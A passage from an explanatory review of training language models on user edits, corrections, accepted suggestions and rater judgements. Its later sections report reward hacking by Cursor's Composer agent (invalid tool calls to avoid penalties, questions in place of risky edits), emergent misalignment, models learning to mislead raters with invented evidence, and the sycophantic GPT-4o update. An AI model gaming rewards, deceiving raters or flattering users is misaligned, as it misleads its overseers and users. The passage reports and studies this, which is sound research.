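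P(B preferred to A) = π_ref(A) q(B | A) / [π_ref(A) q(B | A) + π_ref(B) q(A | B)]

Only the ratio of the two q terms matters, so the balance equation lets us replace q(B | A) with π*(B) and q(A | B) with π*(A). After substituting the formula for π*, every term contains π_ref(A) π_ref(B) / Z, which cancels. This leaves

P(B preferred to A) = exp(−c(B)/β) / [exp(−c(A)/β) + exp(−c(B)/β)] = σ((c(A) − c(B))/β)

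This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of −c/β. The paper's displayed result omits the division by β, but the formula for π* requires it.

A small example adapted from the paper's appendix confirms this. Suppose the model writes the original draft, the half-fixed email and the good email equally often. Whichever one the user receives, she ends up with the good email with probability 2/3 and with each of the others with probability 1/6. Any change has a cost of 1. The average cost is then 5/6 when she receives the draft and 1/3 when she receives the good email, a difference of 1/2. She turns the draft into the good email four times as often as the reverse, so the balance equation requires exp(0.5/β) = 4, which gives a β of about 0.36. In logged pairs of these two emails, the good one is the edited version 80% of the time. The formula also gives 80% with the 1/β factor, but would give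 62% without it.

The missing factor could affect training, because the paper's DPO loss already multiplies the policy's log ratios by β. With unlimited data from this user, a policy trained with that loss would write the good email about 47 times as often as the draft, instead of 4 times. Setting the multiplier to 1 would fix this. Developers tune the multiplier by experiment anyway, so the practical harm is probably small.

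A bigger problem is that the balance equation requires people to sometimes make good emails worse. The user in the example turns the good email back into the draft one time in six. A real user who changes "4 May" to "14 May" would presumably never make the opposite change for the same order. The left side of the equation would then be infinite, while the right side is finite. The equation seems better suited to matters of taste, where people edit in both directions, than to matters of fact.

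### When each signal should work best

The paper's other assumption is that the user has a probability of at least γ of producing the best response, whatever the draft. Together with the balance equation, this implies that if users repeatedly edited one another's versions, the distance between any initial set of drafts and the target policy would shrink by at least a fraction γ with every pass.

SFT on edited text teaches the model the result of a single editing pass. Suppose the original model's distance from the target policy is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. After one pass, the remaining distance is at most 0.06 if γ is 0.9, but it can be as large as 0.54 if γ is 0.1. Collecting more edits of the same kind doesn't reduce that distance. The theory therefore favours SFT when users usually make all the changes they want, or when the original model is already close to the target policy.

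DPO uses only the ranking of the two versions, so its guarantee doesn't depend on γ. The guarantee does require the logged pairs to cover the kinds of response that the trained policy might produce. This coverage is easier to achieve if the policy stays close to the original model.

A learned cost should work better when edits are incomplete and the pairs cover too little, as long as the original model already writes good responses fairly often and a simple function can predict the cost. The proof also uses a cautious version of the learned cost, which assigns each response the highest cost still consistent with the data.

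To test these predictions, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B draft summaries and emails, which a second model, Qwen 3 32B, then edited. The editor received a list of preferences that the drafting model couldn't see, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". Thorough editors applied the whole list, while partial editors applied a random part of it. The training data contained 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. In the final test, a thorough editor always edited the 200 new drafts, even if the training data had come from a partial editor.

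One additional method combined the losses for SFT and DPO. Another trained all three models (SFT, DPO and combined), then gradually learned during the test which one needed the least editing. The table gives the average edit cost per draft, so lower is better:

| Training | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
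| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As predicted, SFT did much worse on summaries when it learned from partial editors, but DPO did not. DPO also beat SFT on emails with both kinds of editor. But on summaries with thorough editors, DPO's drafts needed more editing than the untrained model's. (The cost can exceed 1 because an editor can add more words than the draft contained.) The theory doesn't explain this result well, but repetition may have contributed. The DPO and combined models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off repeated passages before scoring.

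The combined loss did far better than the others on summaries, but with partial editors it gave almost no improvement on emails. None of the theorems covers the combined loss. When Llama 3.3 70B did the editing in the final test, the combined loss also beat DPO on emails from thorough editors, by 0.24 to 0.30. The ranking on emails therefore depends partly on the editor.

The study used simulated users instead of people. A partial editor was a model given a random selection of preferences, whereas a busy person would probably fix the worst or easiest faults. The simulated users also never gave up on a draft. The researchers didn't run the reinforcement learning method because it was difficult to implement, so the prediction about learned costs remains untested.

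### Writing the user's preferences down

If a user's edits follow a few stable preferences, a developer may not need to retrain the model at all. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed PRELUDE, a framework in which a model infers a written description of what the user wants and adds it to later prompts. Their algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

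1. The user asks for an email or a summary.
2. The software finds the most similar earlier requests, for example the closest five, along with the preferences it inferred from each.
3. A language model merges these into one description, such as "short, informal, no closing".
4. The model writes a draft using the description.
5. If the user makes more than a small edit, the model infers a new preference that would explain it. Otherwise the software keeps the description it used.
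6. The software stores the result for future requests.

In step 5, if the user leaves a draft unedited, CIPHER assumes that the description was right. Gao and colleagues say that if the model were instead asked to explain the lack of edits, it would wrongly conclude that the user has no preference.

Unlike fine-tuning, this approach doesn't require a company with millions of users to train and safety-test a separate model for each one, and users can read and correct the descriptions of their preferences. But CIPHER can only help with what the model can already do when asked. For example, if the model can't find out when Mr Dunn's part will arrive, a note that the user prefers correct dates won't help.

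Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4 as both the writer and the user. The simulated user's preferences depended on the type of document: emails about personal problems had to be informal, for instance, while reports to superiors had to be respectful. The writer had to infer this from the text. The table shows the total number of tokens edited over 200 requests, using the best version of each method for each task:

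| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits placed in the prompt | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preferences placed in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by nearly a third on summaries and by 73% on emails. Using a single description for all documents produced worse summaries than no learning, probably because it imposed one document's style on another. Fine-tuning on one person's edits carries the same risk if the model has no information about which kind of document each edit came from.

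When the researchers asked GPT-4, which simulated the user, to edit a draft directly, it always changed something, even if the draft already met the user's preferences. They therefore had it first decide whether an edit was necessary. Real people may instead leave small faults alone to save time.

Two small tests did involve people. In the first, seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, each with one from CIPHER and one from the method that puts past edits in the prompt. The majority preferred CIPHER's summary in 11 pairs. In the second, three people edited a mixture of summaries to match preferences that the researchers had given them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the given preferences in the prompt. Because the editors were following instructions, the second test doesn't show whether CIPHER can infer a person's own preferences.

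### Learning from what the user says next

In a chat, people often complain instead of editing. A user who sees the wrong date may reply "No, it's 14 May." Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn such replies into training signals by self-distillation. The model again serves as its own expert, but it sees the user's next message instead of a demonstration:

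1. The model answers a prompt and the user replies.
2. The trainers give the same model the original prompt again, together with the reply, which they label as a future message from the user.
3. The model doesn't write a new answer. It only gives a probability for each token of the old answer.
4. The trainers compare these with the probabilities the model gave without the reply. They make a token more likely if its probability rose, and less likely if it fell.

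The weight on each token is the one used in on-policy distillation:

log (probability with the reply ÷ probability without it)

Suppose the model gave "4" a probability of 0.6 when it wrote the email, but only 0.03 once the prompt includes "No, it's 14 May." The weight is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3.0, so training makes "4" much less likely. If the word "part" has the same probability in both cases, its weight is 0. A complaint about a whole email therefore mostly affects the word that caused it, and nobody has to write a corrected version or choose between responses. As with on-policy distillation, though, training lowers the probability of "4" without specifically raising that of "14".

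The training data came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kleine Buening and colleagues first used WildFeedback, a subset of about 20,000 conversations selected for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision. In about 6,000 of these, the user never replied to the model's answer, so they trained on the other 14,000. They then repeated the experiment with 14,000 conversations chosen at random from the whole of WildChat. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

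| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | IFEval (following instructions) | Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | Arena-Hard (creative writing) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and they shrink or disappear without the selection step. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the chat score rose from 37.9 to 46.1, but the score for mathematics and coding fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The method depends on the model's ability to infer what a reply implies about its answer, which smaller models may do less reliably.

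These experiments used real users' replies to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not to the Qwen models being trained. The Qwen models therefore learned from other models' mistakes, which removes the main advantage of on-policy training. The chat and Arena-Hard scores came from model judges, not people.

The paper also tested SFT on the logged answers, which reduced Qwen3-4B's chat score from 37.9 to 18.9. This result is weak evidence about learning from corrections, because the model was trained on the answers users had responded to, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. ILF would be a closer comparison because it trains on rewritten answers.

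Many replies have nothing to do with the previous answer. When a simulated user requested an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the weights were close to 0, so the model learned almost nothing from the second message. This is a sensible default, but it treats a user who was satisfied with the email the same as one who gave up on it.

In further tests with simulated users, the method adapted quickly to individual preferences. After 50 exchanges with a user who wanted short, casual answers, a model judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the model's behaviour reversed too. This flexibility is also a risk, because the method doesn't distinguish useful corrections from attempts to make the model misbehave. Users may also encourage flattery, as happened with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew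 in 2025.

### Why feedback should follow the draft

Another advantage of an edit over an independent demonstration is that it keeps whatever was already right. Kara and Ersoy (2026) studied this difference in mathematics in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. Their learner, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote a step-by-step solution, and a copy of the model acting as its expert then received either a reference solution or a critique by a larger model. The critique, written with access to the reference solution, repeated the learner's correct steps, replaced the first wrong one and continued from there.

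The learner solved 35.8% of test problems per attempt with the critiques, 30.6% with the reference solutions and 19.7% with GRPO, which used only the correctness of the final answer. The 5-point gap between critiques and reference solutions is weak evidence by itself, because the test set had just 30 problems and each figure is the best among several checkpoints on that same set.

The token weights may explain the gap. With a reference solution, even correct steps got negative weights, because the reference used different wording or a different route to the answer. With a critique, correct steps got positive weights and the negative weights clustered around the error. The annotator's edited version of the draft is more like the critique, while her own email to Mr Dunn is like the reference solution, since a model might learn from it to avoid harmless phrases only because she worded them differently.

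Kara and Ersoy also found that when a critique repeated the wrong step before correcting it, the model tended to copy the error, and the weights on the wrong tokens became positive. When a critique said that a step was correct without repeating it, the weights on that step became negative. A user who writes "You said 4 May, but it should be 14 May" also repeats the error before correcting it. The experiment had no users and covered only mathematics, so it is unknown whether such replies cause the same problem in ordinary conversations.

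### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Companies that make coding assistants have far more of this kind of data than researchers do, although they publish fewer details. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions, using more than 400 million requests a day.

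In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether it leads to more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

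The policy gradient method that Cursor uses needs data from the current model, so after each update the company sends the new version to users and collects their reactions before training again. This cycle took between 1.5 and 2 hours. The training is therefore on-policy in the same sense as DAgger, but users supply only judgements. If a user rejected a suggestion and typed something else, that text would be a correction, but it is not used in the reward.

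The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model apparently improved mainly by making fewer suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

GitHub reports a similar pattern for a competing feature in its Copilot assistant. It compared each new release with the version that programmers were using at the time. The last column below multiplies the other two, on the assumption that the acceptance rate refers to the suggestions shown:

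| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

A higher acceptance rate can therefore mean better suggestions, as in April, or just fewer bad ones. Fewer interruptions are valuable too, and before the May release some programmers had complained about too many suggestions. But others wanted the feature to be more active, so a single threshold can't suit everyone.

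GitHub's account is also a rare report of imitation failing because the company chose the wrong record of people's work. GitHub first trained the model on pull requests, the sets of changes that programmers submit for review. The model then edited unfinished code so rarely that it performed worse than a general-purpose model. Pull requests contain the final changes but not their order or the attempts programmers abandoned, and they capture few moments when the right action was to do nothing. GitHub then recorded volunteers among its own staff as they edited code, and SFT on these sessions produced the first model that beat general-purpose ones.

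Later, GitHub added reinforcement learning, with a large model grading the suggestions. GitHub says it did this because SFT can't explicitly teach the model what makes a suggestion bad, and because a grader lets the company train on code for which nobody has recorded the right next edit. These reasons resemble the usual arguments for reward models, but GitHub doesn't report how much SFT and reinforcement learning each contributed.

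### Who edits and who leaves

A log of users' behaviour contains only the actions that the software recorded, so it can make bad drafts look good. Suppose an assistant writes short and long drafts of emails. Every user edits the short ones, with an average edit size of 0.2. The long ones are often so bad that 60% of users close them and write their own email elsewhere. The other 40% get drafts that are nearly right, and their average edit size is 0.1. A developer who looks only at completed edits concludes that long drafts are better. If abandoning a draft counted as an edit of size 1, the average for long drafts would be 0.64.

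A user's silence is ambiguous too, since they may not have noticed the wrong date or may never have sent the email. In WildFeedback, roughly 30% of conversations ended after a single answer, and researchers can't tell from the data how many of those users got what they wanted.

Software often has to use an arbitrary rule to decide whether a user has rejected a suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source code completion system that records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. It therefore records a rejection even when the programmer stops to answer the phone or types the same code by hand.

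The people who respond may also differ from those who don't. Someone who writes fifty emails a day supplies far more edits than someone who writes one a week, so a model trained on the pooled edits mostly learns the first person's preferences. GitHub avoided the problem of missing edits by recording sessions, but it recorded its own staff, who may not work the way its customers do.

Reinforcement learning can make these gaps worse, because a policy can learn to produce failures that the log omits. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives an example from Cursor's coding agent, Composer, which the company also trains on users' reactions. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because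 it then avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other example is harder to fix, because asking a clarifying question is sometimes right. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and the number of edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. An email assistant trained to minimise editing could similarly exploit drafts that users abandon, if the developer leaves those drafts out of the average.

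Training a model to copy users' edits is less likely to teach it to avoid feedback, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't reward it for doing so. But the training data still depends on which drafts users choose to correct. If they fix small errors and abandon drafts with large ones, the data will contain many examples of small repairs and few of what to write when the whole approach is wrong.

Cursor also measured whether the agent's edits remained in the code, which goes beyond the user's immediate reaction. In a randomised comparison for Composer 1.5, edits remained 2.28% more often after training on users' reactions, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Random assignment gives both versions a similar mix of users, so users' choice of version can't explain the result. But it doesn't remove the bias from users who leave afterwards. To do that, a developer would have to compare an outcome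 it can record for everyone, such as whether the user finished the task.

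## Experiments on errors in human demonstrations and judgements

Even if a developer could record how every user reacted, training on those reactions would still assume that people can write the right answer, or at least recognise it. Researchers have tested both assumptions and found that some errors come from people's mistakes, while one of the best-studied errors arises from demonstrations that are entirely correct.

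### True answers the model doesn't know

In a 2023 talk at Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that training a model to copy correct answers can teach it to hallucinate, meaning to state plausible falsehoods. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as a store of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to turn those facts into answers. If the training data include a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi", a model that has already stored this fact learns to answer from its stored facts. But if the data include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and pretraining never covered it, the model learns to supply a name it hasn't stored. The annotator who wrote "Solo" gave a correct answer but had no way to see which facts the model had stored.

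Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, developed the argument against training a model on answers it doesn't know. This does little harm if the model only memorises the answers, but trainers want it to generalise from its examples, and from these it learns to make things up. Copying a stronger model has the same problem because the two models know different things. The learner may also copy the stronger model's "I don't know" on questions the learner could have answered.

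Schulman and Goldberg both saw reinforcement learning as the remedy for invented answers. The model is scored on answers it generates itself, and because invented ones usually score badly, it learns to admit ignorance. Goldberg suggested a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. This scoring needs a grader who can tell which answers are wrong. Schulman acknowledged that annotators often lack the information to check a claim, and that a ranking doesn't record how much worse the false answer is.

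One reader of Goldberg's post objected that in the InstructGPT experiments, the SFT models made things up less often than the RLHF models. Another replied that this result came from pooling models of different sizes, and that SFT's advantage held only for the largest. Neither point settles whether training on unfamiliar facts leads models to make things up, because the models also differed in many other ways.

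### Adding facts and losing others

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S model on short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out what the model already knew, they first had it answer each question 170 times, using ten different sets of examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that differed only in their share of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

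The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had barely begun to learn them. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and its accuracy on the test questions was lower. With a dataset that was half unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Gekhman and colleagues summarised all their runs with a formula:

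accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. When half the dataset is unknown examples, learning all of them raises U from 0 to 0.5. This gives a predicted drop of 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which matches the measured drop.

Training only on unknown facts did far more damage. Accuracy on the facts the model had known best fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that weren't in the training data.

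The model trained on the half-unknown dataset became less accurate because it lost facts it used to know, which isn't quite what Schulman and Goldberg predicted. A greater willingness to guess can't explain the drop, because the model answered every test question both at the early stopping point and after 50 passes.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for the cause of this loss by fine-tuning models on invented facts, some about entities with realistic names and others about entities named by random strings. Facts about realistic names caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts, while even a million facts about random strings caused almost none. After learning that a made-up place called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. A general habit of ungrounded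 answering should have done the same harm in both cases, so the main cause seems to be interference between facts that the model represents in similar ways. This fits a finding in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that a model forgets less during fine-tuning if it is penalized for moving its token probabilities away from those of an earlier copy. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of known and unknown facts lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 percentage points from its peak. With the penalty, the drop was about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts. The penalty works much like the KL penalty in RLHF, so RLHF may partly avoid this kind of forgetting, though for a reason unrelated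 to human judgement.

Schulman's explanation does better on questions whose answers the model never knew. Gekhman and colleagues cite work by Kang and others (2024), who found that a fine-tuned model responds to such questions by imitating the training answers attached to facts it didn't know. If those answers were confident, it gives confident answers. If they were "I don't know", it should say that instead. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with their half-unknown dataset by replacing every unknown answer with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, their figures imply the following results for all test questions:

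| Training answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

With the new labels, right answers fell by about 7 points and wrong answers by about 35. Supervised training can therefore teach a model to abstain, which Goldberg had thought hard to do without reinforcement learning. But the trainers must first find out what the model knows, and an annotator who writes answers can't test each fact 170 times.

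### Whether corrections avoid the problem

A correction begins with the model's own draft, so it may stay closer to what the model knows. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to keep responses within the model's knowledge, starting from 3,468 prompts with crowd-written responses. For one method, they broke each response into separate claims and asked the untrained model, Qwen3 4B, five questions about each. If it couldn't recall a claim consistently, another model rewrote the response without that claim, or as a refusal if too little remained. Qwen3 4B failed to recall about a fifth of the claims that required factual knowledge.

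They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and compared each claim with the person's Wikipedia page:

| Training responses to factual prompts | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| The model's own | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| The model's own, checked against evidence and rewritten | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
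| Written by people, without claims the model couldn't recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Training on the model's own text didn't help, because that text contained false claims too. Checking and rewriting that text, the closest of these methods to correction, helped somewhat. Removing what the model couldn't recall helped most, but the resulting model refused to write half of the biographies. It produced about half as many supported claims as the model trained on the original responses, and about 2,000 unsupported claims, down from about 9,000. Models did all the checking and rewriting, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do it.

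The fact-checked rewrites only removed claims, but people who correct drafts usually add some too. When the annotator changes "4 May" to "14 May" in the email to Mr Dunn, she adds a date from an order system that the model can't see. Copying this edit teaches the model to write a date it can't know, just as copying an email she wrote herself would. She would avoid this by deleting the date or, if the model has access to the system, by adding a step that looks it up.

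One advantage of corrections over demonstrations written from scratch is that the draft gives the annotator some evidence about what the model has learned. A wrong date in the draft, for example, is a reason to suspect that the model hasn't learned that date. But the evidence is weak, since a model may get a fact wrong once and right the next time.

### Graders who reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put less of the blame on demonstrations and argue that hallucination starts in pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. They expect a pretrained model with well-calibrated probabilities to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear there only once.

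Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

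p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points, so guessing helps only when the model is right more than 75% of the time. Cursor's simplified reward for code suggestions has the same form with t = 0.25, since a rejected suggestion loses a third of what an accepted one gains.

The argument is theoretical, but it undermines the idea that reinforcement learning is enough to stop a model from guessing. RLHF teaches a model to abstain only if raters prefer an honest "I don't know" to a confident mistake, which requires them to notice the mistake. When they can't, RLHF has the same problem as copying. For example, a rater who can't look up Mr Dunn's delivery date will probably prefer an email that states one to an email that says the firm has yet to confirm it.

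### Flawed code and broader misbehaviour

The demonstrations in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), unlike those discussed so far, contained errors. Betley and others fine-tuned safety-trained chat models on responses containing code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also behaved in toxic and harmful ways on general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

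The educational version is the more informative control because the model still learned to write insecure code, but the apparent reason for writing it was different. A programmer who hides a security hole in code for an unsuspecting user is presumably malicious, unlike one who writes the same code for a lesson, and the model may have learned to act like the malicious one. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead treats the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training, which may well be part of it but doesn't by itself explain why the framing mattered.

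A dataset of sabotaged code is also very different from honest work with occasional mistakes. Ordinary annotators' errors are probably much less harmful, and a reviewer who spotted a security hole could correct it before training.

Optimising a reward can have a similar effect. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), from Anthropic, found that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in other situations. RLHF would penalise insecure code if the raters recognised it, but would reward secure and insecure programs equally if the raters only checked that the programs ran.

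### Raters who accept wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judge a model's answers before and after it is trained to please them. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Each model first learned by imitating arguments or programs and was then trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment compares imitation alone with imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

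The story task used two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot responses and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. There weren't enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so a program was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the raters, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. The 35 raters for the story task had access to the story and had three minutes per question. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Raters earned more for correct judgements.

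| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved of the models' answers more often after reinforcement learning, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the second row, raters were wrong more than half the time. They hadn't become careless, since on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the later model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

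Both versions of the story model invented evidence. The copying model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical, and it might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After reinforcement learning, the model argued consistently, and its invented quotations and statistics looked authoritative. Reinforcement learning also made the programs harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs now often passed. In one example, the copying model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's full tests but failed the rater's first test, while the program from the model trained with reinforcement learning passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full tests.

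When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from what the reward measured.

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* argues that the reward measured too little for that paper's result to apply to normal training. The code cut each story to about 480 tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88% of the examples then lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models never saw the story. Under these conditions, a model can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

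In the critique's experiment, both models received the full story and the newer Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during reinforcement learning. When the researchers withheld the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, whereas in their rerun of the original training it had fallen as the reward rose. They tested only the general reward model and used no human raters. Problem descriptions were cut in about 30% of the programming tasks, so the cuts explain the programming results less fully. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, although the paper doesn't mention this.

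The raters' errors were real, but the missing stories change where we should expect to see such errors. A model gains more by being right if the reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it can only learn to persuade if the reward can't. Raters who judge emails without access to the order system can't provide a reward that makes this distinction. Copying mostly avoids this error because it doesn't reward persuasion. However, the models trained by copying weren't much more accurate, and their mistakes were just easier to see.

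### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Raters can also favour an answer because it agrees with them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists this preference among the sources of false statements by language models. Mrinank Sharma and others studied sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They analysed existing human comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. Sharma's team also showed that a model could mislead people, but Wen and colleagues point out that the team had explicitly instructed the model to deceive them.

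In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

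A user who rates an answer to her own question has a stake in it that a paid annotator usually lacks. The critique by ICLR Blogposts makes a similar distinction. It acknowledges that optimising for users' feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but questions whether Wen's experiment shows how much this happens with annotators' feedback.

Training a model to copy annotators' demonstrations would avoid much of the problem of flattery, since annotators gain little by flattering a stranger whose question they are answering. Training on users' edits might still teach a model to flatter. If a user asks for an assessment of his business plan and deletes the criticism before sending the assessment to his partner, a model trained on the edited version learns to leave criticism out.

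### When a higher score means a worse answer

Flattery and false confidence are mistakes by raters that a reward model learns. The reward model also makes mistakes of its own, and these become more serious the harder the policy optimises for its score. An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how. Suppose the reference model writes a good email 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and one with forty apologies 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the true value, plus a mistaken bonus of 0.4 for the forty apologies. The scores are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst email has the highest score. The formula for the best policy under RLHF then gives:

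| Strength of the KL penalty | Share with forty apologies | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With a strong penalty, RLHF mostly replaces mediocre emails with good ones, and the true value rises. As the penalty weakens, RLHF shifts to producing mostly the initially rare email with the mistaken bonus, and the true value falls. The average score rises throughout, so the decline can't be seen from the score alone.

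Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern, called reward over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a policy against a small model's score while tracking the scores from both models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the resulting graph of the two scores against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The gap between the scores is the amount of over-optimisation.

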